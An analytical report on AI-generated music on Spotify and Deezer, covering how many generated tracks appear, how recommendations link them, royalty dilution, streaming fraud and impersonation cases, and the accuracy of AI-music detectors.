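Deezer's running total is hard to reconcile with its daily figures. The company tagged 13.4 million generated tracks in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily* (2026), and had detected 42 million by August 2026. That leaves 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about 118,000 a day, well above the 60,000 to 90,000 a day it reported. Deezer may also have run its detector over older songs, but it doesn't say so. It has a commercial reason to publicise big numbers because it has licensed the detector to other companies since January 2026.

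### A count of Spotify's own catalogue

The best measurement of Spotify comes from *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti and colleagues, 2026), by six researchers at the University of Chicago. They used data that an activist group called Anna's Archive had copied from Spotify and released in December 2025. It included the titles, artists, release dates and play counts of about 256 million tracks, which the group said was 99% of the catalogue. The researchers used the industry's recording codes to remove duplicates, which left 185 million unique tracks, 53 million of them released since the start of 2024. They didn't download any of the music.

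They also mapped Spotify's recommendations. Starting with 200,000 songs from official playlists in 75 countries, they used a public Spotify interface to get the recommendations for each song, then did the same for the recommended songs, until no new ones appeared. This took two weeks in November 2025. They kept the largest group of songs in which following recommendations can lead from any song to any other. It contains 33 million songs and 3.5 billion links between them.

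Neither source shows whether AI made a song. Running a detector would have meant downloading the audio, so the researchers searched Deezer for each song released since January 2024 and copied Deezer's AI label. They found 40.7 million of the 53 million songs. They checked 1,000 albums by hand, and 99.6% of the matches were correct.

Fewer than 1% of the songs released on Spotify each week in January 2024 were AI-generated. By the week of 3 November 2025, the share had passed 40%, with 202,046 generated tracks, 238,646 human-made ones and 60,022 that researchers couldn't find on Deezer. The share is 40% if all the missing tracks are counted as human-made, and 46% if they are excluded.

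Deezer (2025) reported 34% for its own service that month. The two results are close, but they aren't independent, because both come from Deezer's detector. They may differ because the Chicago researchers sorted songs by release date, while Deezer counted everything that arrived, which would include old recordings.

Generated music made up 5.1% of the whole catalogue, or about 9.5 million of 185 million tracks. The share was low because about 132 million of those tracks came out before 2024, when there was very little generated music. Among releases since 2024, it was about 18%. The catalogue share will keep rising even if uploads level off. If Spotify received 90,000 generated tracks and 90,000 others a day and deleted none of them, generated songs would make up about 17% of its catalogue a year later.

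### Songs the count missed or mislabelled

The biggest gap in the study's count is the 75 million spam tracks that Spotify had already deleted. The researchers call these tracks AI-generated and therefore describe their count as a lower bound, but nobody outside Spotify knows how many of them actually were. If one in ten were, that would add 7.5 million to the 9.5 million still on the service. The study is therefore a better guide to how much AI-generated music listeners could find on Spotify than to how much people had tried to upload.

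Another gap is the 12.3 million recent songs that the researchers couldn't find on Deezer. Most come from countries where Deezer isn't available, such as India and Russia. If generated songs were as common among them as among the labelled songs, the catalogue share would be 6.6% instead of 5.1%. Some may be missing from Deezer because they were made with AI. When the researchers uploaded their own generated songs, the distributor Landr held six back from Deezer because it wrongly believed that Deezer doesn't accept AI music.

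Deezer's practice of labelling whole albums, by contrast, inflates the count. According to *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (Deezer, 2026), the tag means that the detector found at least one generated track on the album. The Chicago researchers counted every track on such an album as generated. They say this is safe because well-known acts that use AI, such as the Velvet Sundown and the producer Timbaland, use it on every song they release through those projects. A few famous acts are weak evidence for that, and the researchers themselves found about 69,000 artists with both generated and human-made songs.

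Still, the error probably isn't large. Deezer had tagged over 14 million albums by October 2026 and detected 42 million generated tracks, an average of about three per album. Many of these releases must be singles or very short, and a label on a single can't wrongly cover other tracks.

Deezer says its detector misses about two generated tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. At those rates, it would have wrongly flagged at most about 3,000 of the roughly 31 million human-made songs and missed about 19,000 generated ones, which wouldn't change any of the results. But the detector missed all the songs that the researchers had made with DiffRhythm and ACE-Step, two free generators that run on a home computer. So they trained a detector for those two and ran it on 10,000 supposedly human-made songs from October and November 2025. It flagged only 0.4% of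 them, so very few people seem to be releasing music made with these programs.

People who deliberately disguise Suno songs would be a more serious problem, since the researchers found that songs with simple changes to the audio got past Deezer's detection. Deezer told them it had found little evidence of users doing this, but that is only mildly reassuring because Deezer would miss any songs that were disguised successfully.

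Nobody outside Spotify can confirm that the leaked data cover 99% of the catalogue. The leak does contain 99.4% of the songs on the recommendation map, which is good evidence of coverage for songs that Spotify recommends but weaker evidence for obscure songs, which the map was less likely to include. The paper describes the leak as covering Spotify up to July 2025, yet the paper's weekly figures run to November. The leak must contain later releases, because the map has only 97,000 songs from after July and the last week alone has half a million. The paper doesn't explain how complete these later releases are. The steep rise is well supported, since Deezer's own series also shows it, but the exact share for November 2025 is less certain.

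### A few thousand very busy accounts

The researchers found about 371,000 artists with at least one generated track and 13.3 million with none. Of the artists with generated tracks, 266,000 had released nothing else and 36,000 had switched to generated music after making their own. The other 69,000 had released both kinds. Some of these may never have used a song generator, because a stranger's generated song on a musician's page, like the one Ormella found on hers, would be enough to put the musician in this group.

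Artists who use AI released an average of 27 generated tracks each from 2024 on, about twice as many as active human artists did. They put out five a month, compared with one for human artists. These averages don't describe a typical Suno user very well, because a few accounts have released enormous numbers of tracks, including one with more than 60,000.

Wu and colleagues used the term "slop artist" for anyone who released more than 30 tracks a month. Only 2.7% of the artists who used AI, or 9,891 artists, did so. In 2024 and early 2025, the other artists who used AI released most of the generated music. The slop artists then increased their output, and from October 2025 they released more than all the others combined.

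The definition uses volume alone because the researchers had no way to measure quality. A song takes about a minute to generate, so an enthusiastic hobbyist could pass 30 a month without trying to cheat anyone. The threshold also misses people who work under several names. Someone who spreads 300 songs a month across 30 invented artists releases only ten under each, and the composer Johan Röhr used more than 650 names long before Suno existed. The true concentration could therefore easily be greater than the study suggests.

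The range of styles is better evidence that some accounts aren't run by people with a particular kind of music in mind. The most varied 1% of artists using AI had each released songs in more than 12 genres, and a few had released songs in 57. Wu and colleagues call this "spray and pray", meaning that the uploader tries many kinds of music, hoping that something becomes popular.

High-volume artists get fewer hits per song than other artists who use AI. The researchers counted a song as a hit if it got at least 6,000 plays a month. In the latest month they examined, 254 of the high-volume artists released 1,772 hits, while 2,196 other artists who used AI released 6,703 from a smaller number of songs. Human musicians released about 72,000 hits a month in late 2025. Generated songs therefore made up about one in ten new hits, but over 40% of new releases. That share of hits is higher than complaints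 about unwanted slop would suggest, but 6,000 plays a month is a modest number, and the count doesn't separate out plays by bots.

### Where the recommendations lead

Generated songs made up only 1.2% of the tracks on the recommendation map, or about 400,000 tracks. This is again partly because most music is old. Among songs released since 2024, generated songs made up about 6% of those on the map, a third of their share in the catalogue. About 4% of recent generated songs were on the map, compared with about 15% of other recent songs.

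Wu and colleagues conclude that listeners strongly prefer human-made music. This is plausible, because Spotify bases its recommendations partly on what people play. But the generated songs were newer on average and had less time to collect listeners, which may explain some of the gap.

The few generated songs on the map are tightly linked to one another. Spotify recommended no generated music after 84% of human-made songs, but it recommended at least one other generated song after 93% of generated songs (a chart in the paper shows 97%). On average, a generated song led to 36 other generated songs, nearly 40% of its recommendations. The pattern remained when the researchers removed links between songs by the same artist.

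One innocent explanation would be genre. If most generated songs were lo-fi beats, Spotify might link them simply because lo-fi fans like more lo-fi. To test this, the researchers fitted a formula for the odds that a recommended song is generated:

log odds = −5.173 + 4.555 × A + 0.623 × G

In the formula, A is 1 if the previous song was generated and 0 if a person made it, and G measures how similar the two songs' genres are. When G is zero, the chance that the next song is generated is 0.6% after a human-made song and 35% after a generated one. A generated previous song multiplies the odds by about 95, while a one-point rise in G less than doubles them.

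Genre is therefore not the main reason, but the test doesn't show what is. The researchers suggest that songs from the same few generators resemble one another in ways that genre labels don't capture. The map would look much the same if people who enjoy generated music play a lot of it, or if an uploader had bots play songs in a row to create links between them.

To estimate how often a listener would hear generated music, the researchers simulated 500,000 listening sessions. Each started with a popular human-made song and followed 20 random recommendations, about an hour of music. A generated song came up in 4.4% of the sessions. After one had played, the chance that the next song was also generated was 39%. That fits the account of the Hacker News user whose recommendations filled with AI music after he played a friend's song.

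With a 4.4% chance each hour, somebody who listened this way for an hour a day would have about a 74% chance of hearing at least one generated song within a month, if each day were independent. This would explain how complaints could be common while generated songs remained a tiny part of what Spotify recommended. Real recommendations depend on the listener's history, which the simulation ignored, so some people would hear generated songs far more often and others almost never.

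The map is also more than a year old. It predates the removal of more than 50 million slop and spam tracks from recommendations, which Houghton reported in October 2026. The chance of running into generated music has probably fallen since the map was made, but nobody outside Spotify has published a new one. The 50 million figure is not a count of generated songs. It is five times the number of generated songs the Chicago researchers found in the catalogue, so either many of those tracks weren't generated or the number of generated songs grew very fast in 2026. Deezer's total of 42 million makes fast growth quite possible. Any generated tracks that Spotify stopped recommending but kept in the catalogue still count towards its generated share.

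### How often people press play

Most generated songs go almost unheard, because an uploader can add thousands of songs in a month but listeners have no more time to play them. The Chicago researchers followed a fixed set of songs from January to May 2026 and found that 92.7% of the generated ones had "negligible" plays, compared with 67.5% of the human-made ones.

"Negligible" here means fewer than 1,000 total plays. Spotify doesn't show a play count below that number, so the category includes both songs with 999 plays and songs with none. Two-thirds of the human-made songs are also in this category, so having little or no audience is normal on Spotify and doesn't by itself show that a song is slop. The comparison is also slightly unfair to generated songs, because they were newer and had had less time to reach 1,000 plays.

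The difference is clearer among songs that have an audience. In those five months, 10.5% of human-made songs and 4.7% of generated ones got at least 1,000 plays, so human-made songs were about twice as likely to reach that number. They were ten times as likely to reach 100,000 plays (1.0% against 0.1%) and a hundred times as likely to reach ten million (0.02% against 0.0002%). If these percentages apply to all the songs with labels, about 20 generated songs and about 6,000 human-made ones passed ten million plays.

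Artists who use AI also seem to have trouble keeping the listeners they attract. After a human musician's first big hit, songs released later got about 16 times as many plays a day as songs released before it, compared with five times as many for artists who used AI. Wu and colleagues infer that listeners are less likely to follow artists who use AI from one song to the next. But they defined a big hit as a song in the top 1% of its own category. The top 1% of generated songs have far fewer plays than the top 1% of human-made songs, and a smaller hit would bring in fewer new fans regardless of who made it.

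The study's royalty estimate, based on play counts, implies that generated songs received about 0.3% of Spotify's plays in early 2026. That figure is probably too low, because the study used a fixed set of songs that left out new releases, and generated songs were arriving faster than ever. The estimate also leaves out songs without a visible play count, including nearly nine million generated ones. If each of those had 100 lifetime plays, 880 million plays would be missing.

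Deezer reports a higher figure for its own service, where generated songs received about 0.5% of plays in September 2025 and between 1% and 3% in 2026. Much of this growth may be fraud. In September Deezer judged up to 70% of plays of generated songs fraudulent, which would leave genuine listening at 0.15% of all plays. It later put the fraudulent share for 2025 as a whole at up to 85%. Applying that share to the 2026 figures leaves between 0.15% and 0.45%, so genuine listening may have tripled or not grown at all. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported in May that uploads had risen without a matching sustained rise in listening.

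Deezer attributes the low share to its policy of keeping generated songs out of recommendations. Spotify had no such general rule in early 2026, yet the estimate for its service, 0.3%, falls within Deezer's range for genuine plays. This suggests that most generated songs would find few listeners even when eligible for recommendation. The comparison is rough because the two companies have different audiences and the Spotify figure may include bot plays.

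Fraud made up 8% of all plays on Deezer in 2025. If generated songs get 1% to 3% of plays and 85% of those are fraudulent, they account for 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points of that 8%, so at least two-thirds of the fraudulent plays were of music that wasn't AI-generated.

Generated music can reach many people even with a small share of plays. Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one generated song in the playlists they brought with them. In a separate survey for Deezer, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. People who switch to Deezer may not be typical, and some might have left another service because they were tired of AI music.

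The 57% is still compatible with a very low share of plays, because one generated song in a large collection is enough to be counted. If 0.3% of the songs people save were generated, the chance that someone with 300 saved songs had at least one generated song would be 1 − 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 59%.

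## What generated music takes from human musicians

Generated songs got only about 0.3% of Spotify's plays in early 2026, so they can't have taken much of the average musician's royalties. But musicians may also lose money to fraud, find a stranger's song under their name, or lose the attention of people who might have become fans. Some musicians lose more than others, and the royalty figures include only some of these losses.

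### Diluted royalties

Wu and colleagues counted the generated songs on Spotify and estimated that they earned about 0.3% of royalties in each month from January to May 2026, or $13.4 million in total. Spotify doesn't publish earnings for individual tracks, so the researchers worked from play counts and assumed that each month's royalty pool equalled the 2025 monthly average. Spotify paid out $11 billion in 2025, according to the trade blog AI Musicpreneur, or about $917 million a month.

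The estimate values every play equally, although a play's value depends on where the listener lives. If generated songs are most popular in countries with cheap subscriptions, $13.4 million is too high. The estimate also counts any song with 1,000 lifetime plays as earning royalties, while Spotify requires 1,000 plays within 12 months. This matters little, because most generated songs were less than a year old. Using the 2025 pool probably makes the dollar figure too low. Payouts grew by 10% in 2025, and the same growth again would bring the total to about $14.7 million.

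A musician who earns $10,000 a year from Spotify would have earned $10,000 / 0.997, or about $10,030, if every play of a generated song had gone to human artists in proportion to the plays they already had. That is a loss of about $30. The loss would be the same if the generated plays had never happened, because the royalty pool would stay the same size and each remaining play would earn slightly more.

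Generated songs made up between 1% and 3% of plays on Deezer in 2026. At those shares, the musician would lose between about $100 and $310 only if the service paid for every play. Deezer doesn't pay for the many plays it judges fraudulent.

The loss may be much larger for people who make background music. Dilution reduces every musician's royalties by the same percentage, but generated songs don't draw listeners away from every kind of music equally. Someone who puts on a sleep playlist will accept almost any slow piano piece, so a generated one probably replaces a human pianist rather than a metal band. Suppose human-made background music gets 2% of all plays, and half the plays of generated songs, or 0.15% of all plays, would otherwise have gone to it. Its makers would then have had 2.15% of plays, and one who earns $10,000 would have earned $10,750. These percentages are invented, since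 Wu and colleagues didn't divide royalties by genre, but they illustrate how some musicians could lose $750 even if the average loss is $30.

The volunteer database SoullessMusic estimates that the artists it tracks earn $5.7 million a year. At the rate in the Chicago study, all generated songs on Spotify would earn about $32 million a year, so those artists would account for about 18% of it. It's plausible that a small number of artists earn that much, because in the Chicago study 76.5% of the generated songs that earned anything made less than $10 in five months, and only 1,632 made more than $1,000.

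SlopTracker, the other volunteer site, follows AI-generated songs on Spotify's official playlists. According to 404 Media, the site calculates that the songs' makers are "draining" $0.1188 per second from real artists, which is about $3.7 million a year. The two sites cover different groups of artists, so their figures don't contradict the Chicago estimate. However, neither site's detector is accurate enough to support an estimate to four decimal places.

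Spotify hasn't said what share of royalties goes to generated music. In *FIGHTING IMPERSONATION, SPAM, AND DECEPTION*, part of its September 2025 policy, Spotify warned that spam can dilute the royalty pool and affect the attention honest artists get. According to AI Musicpreneur, Charlie Hellman, Spotify's head of music, wrote in January 2026 that bad actors were using AI to flood streaming services with "low-quality slop" and try to divert royalties. Neither statement includes an estimate of how much money musicians have already lost.

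### What an uploader can earn

Generated songs can be profitable for uploaders even if they cost each human musician very little. Wu and colleagues calculate that a $100 annual subscription to Suno allows about 500 songs a month, or 6,000 a year. A flat-fee distributor charges $26 or less to distribute them all, which brings the total to at most $126, or about two cents a song.

The researchers estimate that a song with 6,000 plays a month, their minimum for a hit, earns roughly $200 a year. That implies about 0.28 cents a play, less than the round figure of 0.4 cents used earlier in this report. An uploader with one such song among 6,000 would make a $74 profit even if the rest earned nothing. A band that spent $5,000 in a studio would need 25 such songs to recover its money within a year.

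The uploader may be able to cover the costs without a hit. At 0.28 cents a play, a song that just reaches Spotify's threshold of 1,000 plays a year earns about $2.80. About 45 such songs would be enough, which is fewer than one in 100 of those uploaded.

On average, generated songs earn far more than they cost. Roughly nine million songs earned $13.4 million in five months, or about $1.50 each. But about 93% of the songs earned nothing, and most accounts that released more than 30 tracks a month had no revenue in January 2026.

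Wu and colleagues found no strong correlation between how many tracks these high-volume artists released and how much they earned. Some of the top earners released only 30 to 50 songs a month but made hundreds of dollars per track. The researchers found nothing obvious that these artists had in common, except that most were international, and speculated that some were using bots.

The $126 doesn't include the uploader's time. Releasing 6,000 songs a year means submitting about 16 every day, each with a title and a cover. Software can do much of that, but someone who does it by hand might earn more from an ordinary part-time job.

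### Bots and the Michael Smith case

Uploaders can use bots to play their songs instead of relying on real listeners. Deezer judged that up to 85% of plays of generated songs on its service in 2025 were artificial. If the share on Spotify were 85%, bots would account for about $11.4 million of the $13.4 million Chicago estimate and real listeners for $2 million. Spotify wouldn't have paid for any bot plays it caught, so its payments for generated songs could be well below the estimate.

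Michael Smith of North Carolina ran the best-documented streaming fraud of this kind. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). He also agreed to give up the $8 million he had made between 2017 and 2024.

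Smith had as many as 10,000 bot accounts playing his music at a time (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*). Prosecutors explained that he used AI to create hundreds of thousands of songs because a streaming service would notice an enormous number of plays of one song (The Washington Times, 2026). At 0.4 cents a play, $8 million requires two billion plays. If Smith spread them over 200,000 songs, each would need only 10,000 plays in seven years, which wouldn't look suspicious. Compton's summary mentions "millions" of fraudulent plays, but a million plays earn only about $4,000, so Chow's figure of billions must be closer.

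Smith's lawyers argued that he shouldn't go to prison, partly because the scheme had hardly affected any artists or songwriters. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that prosecutors and industry groups disputed this. The lawyers were right that individual musicians lost little. Smith took about $1.1 million a year from several services. Even if all of it had come from Spotify, a musician earning $10,000 from a $10 billion annual payout would have lost just over a dollar a year. But together his victims still lost $8 million. Few people would notice a missing dollar, which helps explain how he could continue for seven years.

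The prosecutor told the court that Smith also lied when streaming services asked about suspicious activity. Prosecutors had wanted a sentence of nearly four years. The Music Fights Fraud Alliance had told the judge that people were drawn to this kind of fraud because they saw little legal risk. A prison sentence may change that for Americans, but it will do less to deter someone running bots from a country that doesn't prosecute streaming fraud.

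Cooke describes Smith as the first streaming fraudster convicted in the United States. Denmark had already convicted a man known as the "music thief", who released other people's music under his own name. Smith started his fraud years before Suno and Udio became widely available. AI gave him enough songs to hide his bots, but the money came from the bots' plays. Most fraudulent plays on Deezer are of music that isn't AI-generated.

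### Songs under other people's names

In July 2025 a song called "Together" appeared on the official Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a country singer-songwriter who died in 1989. It sounded vaguely like a slow country ballad, and its AI-generated cover image showed a man who looked nothing like Foley. Craig McDonald, whose label manages Foley's recordings, said the song was nowhere near Foley's style. He thought Spotify could prevent such uploads "if they had the will to do so", according to Digital Watch's *Spotify under fire for AI-generated songs on memorial artist pages*.

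Spotify reported "Together" to its distributor, SoundOn, and removed it for breaking the rules on deceptive content. The same uploader, calling itself Syntax Error, was linked to another generated song released the week before under the name of Guy Clark, a Grammy-winning songwriter who died in 2016. Spotify didn't explain how Syntax Error was able to use either man's name.

Dead musicians and inactive bands are convenient targets because a new release under their names is more likely to go unnoticed. By October 2025 Michigan Public had reported similar uploads to the pages of Sophie, an electronic musician who died in 2021, and the defunct band Uncle Tupelo. But uploaders impersonate working musicians too. The British folk singer Emily Portman, who hadn't released an album since 2022, learned about her supposed new album, "Orca", when a fan congratulated her on it. She told AFP that the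 song titles were like ones she might have written, but that she soon recognised the music as AI (AFP's *'Easiest scam in the world'* (2025)). "Orca" was on Apple Music as well as Spotify.

Spotify can also send listeners to the fakes. Justin Chesarek, a drummer in Atlanta, had just used a recording by the late jazz musician Nat Adderley in a lesson when Spotify recommended a new Adderley track, dated 2026. It had a generic beat and no trumpet. One of the pictures with the fake releases showed a musician with three hands, as Chesarek told The Honest Broker's *Is Spotify Enabling Massive Impersonation of Famous Jazz Musicians?*

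On 31 March 2026, the Danish pianist Carsten Dahl found a song called "Midnight Jazz on Your Skin" on his Spotify profile. The credits listed him as a saxophonist, among other things, though he had nothing to do with the song. Dahl, who had 50,000 monthly listeners, called it identity theft. He asked Spotify to remove the song and got what looked like a form reply, according to *Kaldes pirateri på speed* (Lehmann, 2026), an article for the Danish culture site Kulturmonitor.

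Dahl then went to the Danish Musicians' Union, which passed the case to the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. The Alliance got the song removed from his profile, but listeners could still find it on a second profile that was also called Carsten Dahl. Dahl decided to take his own music off Spotify from 1 May. That week a Danish radio programme spoke to eight jazz musicians who had had the same problem, including Thomas Blachman and Chris Minh Doky.

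Spotify told the programme that music reaches it through a complex supply chain and that the whole industry should share responsibility for keeping out fakes. Distributors do share the blame, but other services had handled the song better. Thomas Heldrup, a lawyer at the Rights Alliance, said Amazon and YouTube Music had never attached it to Dahl's profile. The song wasn't on Deezer at all, and Heldrup thought this might be because of Deezer's efforts against AI music. But Deezer carries plenty of generated songs, so the distributor may not have sent it there.

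Jens Skov Thomsen, of another Danish musicians' union, complained that anyone can upload a song and the artist then has to get it taken down. He wanted artists to approve releases first. Spotify was then testing a feature that lets them do this, called Artist Profile Protection. *It's piracy at AI speed*, his union's English account on artisten.dk, goes further, claiming that fake tracks deprive musicians of the chance to earn money from their real ones. That seems exaggerated, because the real tracks stay on the profile and keep earning royalties.

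Impersonation probably costs most victims little in royalties. The fake song on Ormella's page earned only a few dollars on its first day. Dahl may have lost far more by leaving Spotify. If each of his monthly listeners played three of his songs a month, he would be giving up about $600 a month at 0.4 cents a play, before his label took its share. The fakes also do harm that royalties don't measure. They take up musicians' time and confuse their fans, and a fan who hears a bad song under Dahl's name may decide that he has got worse.

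### Lost attention

A generated song can also take a place in a playlist or a set of recommendations that could have gone to a human musician. Before Spotify tightened its filters, human musicians as a group lost few recommendations this way, roughly one in every 275. This estimate is based on the Chicago researchers' simulation of listening sessions, in which 4.4% of sessions included a generated song and there was a 39% chance that another followed. That works out to about 0.07 generated songs in each session of 20.

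Newcomers probably lost more than established musicians. The 0.3% is a share of all the music people play, including decades of old favourites. But new musicians compete for attention with other new releases, and generated songs made up about one in ten new hits in late 2025. A small loss can also push a song below Spotify's payment threshold. A song that would have had 1,002 plays in a year earns nothing if it loses three of them. The musician loses only about $4, but that may be all the song would have earned.

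Play counts also miss some of the attention that human musicians lose. A song skipped within 30 seconds earns no royalties, but it has still taken up a recommendation. Spotify says it looked at songs that listeners were skipping, ignoring or saying they didn't want to hear, and found that these were "consistently ones identified as slop or spam", according to Paul. It then filtered 50 million tracks out of recommendations. That suggests unwanted songs had been wasting some listeners' time, though Spotify hasn't said how often it had recommended them. The finding is partly circular, because Spotify uses listeners' reactions to decide which songs are slop or spam.

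Losing a listener can cost a musician much more than losing a play. Spotify calls fans' support at concerts one of artists' most important sources of income. If a recommendation would have led one person to buy a $25 ticket, losing that recommendation costs as much as losing 6,250 plays at 0.4 cents each. Most recommendations don't lead to a ticket sale, and nobody has measured how many sales musicians have lost to generated songs.

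### Forecasts of lost income

Some forecasts of musicians' losses are far higher than any losses researchers have measured so far. CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, commissioned a forecast that 24% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028. For a musician who earns $10,000 a year, that would be $2,400, compared with the $30 implied by the Chicago estimate.

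CISAC's forecast concerns creators' income more broadly, while the $30 covers only Spotify royalties. Creators also may not lose the revenue that is "at risk". For dilution on Spotify alone to reduce musicians' royalties there by 24%, generated songs would need to account for 24% of all plays, or 80 times their share in early 2026.

To get there by the end of 2028, their share would have to grow nearly fivefold every year. Uploads of generated songs to Deezer grew about that fast between January 2025 and June 2026, but seem to have levelled off since. Genuine listening to these songs may have tripled or not grown at all. More uploads alone don't push human musicians below the payment threshold, because musicians lose royalties only when generated songs get plays. So far, the evidence from streaming offers little support for a loss as large as 24%, though better generators could change what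 people choose to play.

A Danish forecast is even harder to reconcile with current streaming royalties. HBS Economics prepared it for Koda, which represents Danish songwriters, and IFPI Denmark, which represents record companies. The firm estimated that the Danish music industry could lose 6.9 billion kroner (roughly $1 billion) by 2030 if politicians did nothing, according to artisten.dk. Spread over five years, that would be $200 million a year in Denmark alone, about six times what generated songs earn on Spotify worldwide at the Chicago study's rate.

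Much of such a loss would therefore have to come from faster growth or from outside Spotify. A company that needs music for an advert can generate it instead of paying a composer. The composer could lose that fee without any drop in plays, since the generated song may never reach a streaming service. Concern about this kind of work may be justified, but the organisations that commissioned the forecasts represent people who would benefit from stronger copyright protection, so they have an interest in high estimates. Testing those estimates would require figures on what advertisers, film producers and other clients spend on human composers, which Spotify's play counts don't provide.

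## Whether generated music can be detected and stopped at upload

Tidal can refuse to pay for generated songs only if it can recognise them, and Bandcamp's ban and Deezer's labels depend on the same ability. The best detectors now recognise unaltered songs from Suno and Udio almost every time. They do much worse on songs that mix human and generated parts, and on songs from generators they weren't trained on. Distributors could stop generated songs before they reach any service, but when researchers tested distributors in late 2025, most of the generated songs got through.

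### How the leading method works

A song generator usually starts by composing the song in compressed form, as a short list of numbers for each moment of music. A second part of the model, the decoder, then expands those numbers into sound, which takes tens of thousands of values per second. The leading detection method looks for traces of the decoder in the sound, regardless of the composition.

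Deezer's researchers explain where the traces come from in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025). Many decoders expand the signal in stages. Each stage inserts zeros between the values and then smooths over the gaps with a small filter. Inserting zeros makes the sound's spectrum, the graph of how much energy it has at each frequency, repeat at regular intervals. Because the original graph has a tall peak at zero frequency, the copies add a row of small, evenly spaced peaks. The filter is too simple to remove them all.

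If a stage takes in f values per second and multiplies their number by k, the peaks appear at the frequencies

0, f, 2f, … up to ⌊k/2⌋ × f

where the brackets mean rounding down. A stage that expands the signal eightfold therefore leaves five peaks. Later stages copy the peaks from earlier ones. EnCodec, a widely used open-source decoder, has stages of 8, 5, 4 and 2, which multiply to 320, so it leaves 161 peaks. At 48,000 values per second, they are 150 hertz apart.

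The detector finds such peaks by averaging the spectrum over the recording, which blurs the changing notes and chords together but leaves the decoder's peaks in place. It then subtracts the smooth background and keeps a band from about 5,000 to 16,000 hertz, which leaves out most of the melody. A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, learns from examples how much weight to give each frequency and adds the weighted values into a score. It has about 10,000 adjustable numbers, while a rival AI model with similar results has 20 million. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, recalls in TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* that his team started with complicated methods before discovering that it didn't need a big AI to catch AI songs.

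The position of the peaks depends on the decoder's design, not on the music used to train it. When the researchers trained one design four times, with three music collections and different random starting points, the peaks appeared in the same places each time. So Suno can't remove them just by training on better music. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) still found the peaks in songs from Suno's version 5.

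### How often detectors are wrong

Wu and colleagues, the Chicago researchers who counted generated songs on Spotify, also tested four detectors on 1,000 songs from Suno and Udio and 1,000 human songs released before 2021, when neither generator existed. An open-source version of Deezer's method did best, with 99.6% accuracy. When the researchers set it to wrongly flag only 0.1% of the human songs, it caught 99.6% of the generated ones. The runner-up, based on an earlier Deezer design, caught 68% at the same false-positive rate.

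The weakest of the four, SpecTTTra, did only somewhat better than guessing, although its makers had reported catching between 78% and 100% of songs, depending on the generator. A detector's score in its makers' own test is evidently a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. SoullessMusic, the volunteer database, relies partly on models from the same project, according to 404 Media.

A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but services receive a lot of music. If musicians upload 50,000 human-made tracks a day, the detector wrongly flags

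50,000 × 0.001 = 50

of them every day, or about 18,000 a year. Deezer receives nearer 90,000 such tracks a day, which would mean 90 mistakes. If its commercial detector is as accurate as the company says, with fewer than one error in 10,000, the number would be below nine. The Chicago figure is also imprecise, because 0.1% of 1,000 songs is a single song. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

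Almost all the flags would still be correct. With 50,000 generated tracks arriving on the same day, the detector would flag 49,800 of them, and only about one flag in 1,000 would fall on a human-made track. The share of wrong flags is higher when generated music is rare. A small label might have one generated track for every 100 human-made ones, and then about 9% of the flags would be wrong.

*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, October 2026) was a harder test, covering 11 detectors and 361,166 tracks, including music from ten generators. The researchers' version of Deezer's method was 97.6% accurate in the main test. They then ran it on 8,672 tracks that musicians had uploaded to a free archive before 2010, and it wrongly flagged 5.6% of them, or nearly 500, as AI-generated. The next best detector they reported flagged about 20% of these old tracks, and most of the rest flagged more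 than 40%, including some that had been nearly perfect in the main test.

At a false positive rate of 5.6%, the detector would wrongly flag 2,800 of the 50,000 daily uploads. That is probably too pessimistic for Deezer, which has tuned its own system for years. The short excerpts Liu and colleagues used don't explain much of the error rate. Ten seconds gives the melody less time to blur, but *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2026) reports a false positive rate of only 0.025% on excerpts of that length. A more likely reason is that a detector trained on ten generators looks for more patterns, so it has more chances to find one in a human song by accident.

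Detectors also wrongly flag some genres more than others. In *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, Boisvert (2026) reports that commercial tools wrongly flag electronic music most often, including synthesizer tracks from the 1980s. They also wrongly flag darkwave and post-punk songs. With Deezer's method, this could happen because a sequencer repeats tones so steadily that they don't blur when the detector averages them. Boisvert calls the effect on independent musicians catastrophic but doesn't say how many are affected.

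Two disputes with TuneCore show what musicians may have to do when their work is wrongly flagged as AI-generated. In April 2026, TuneCore's parent company, Believe, announced that it would use detection to block music from unlicensed generators, possibly even if AI had made only part of a track. *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how TuneCore questioned a new EP that month by Zao, an American metalcore band that had been a customer for more than ten years. The band published its recording files to prove that the EP wasn't AI-generated, and at first couldn't reach a person who could explain the problem. The Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026) reports that the dancehall veteran Papa Michigan also had a song flagged, and responded with a post showing the studio and the musicians who had played on it.

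Musicians who lost songs in DistroKid's takedowns that autumn also complained that nobody had warned them. *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reports that one of them, McGwire, said DistroKid had removed six of his songs, including one for supposedly sampling a record that came out two years after his own. DistroKid attributed the removals to copyright claims by Universal, not to AI detection, and called their number very small. But musicians whose songs were wrongly flagged as AI-generated would have to deal with the same slow customer support.

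A human reviewer can check the results of Deezer's method because the peaks show up on a graph. Many other detectors give only a percentage. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) warns against reading such a number as the "percentage of AI content" in a song. A score of 95% from a site like SlopTracker is a reason to look further, but it doesn't measure how much of the song a machine made.

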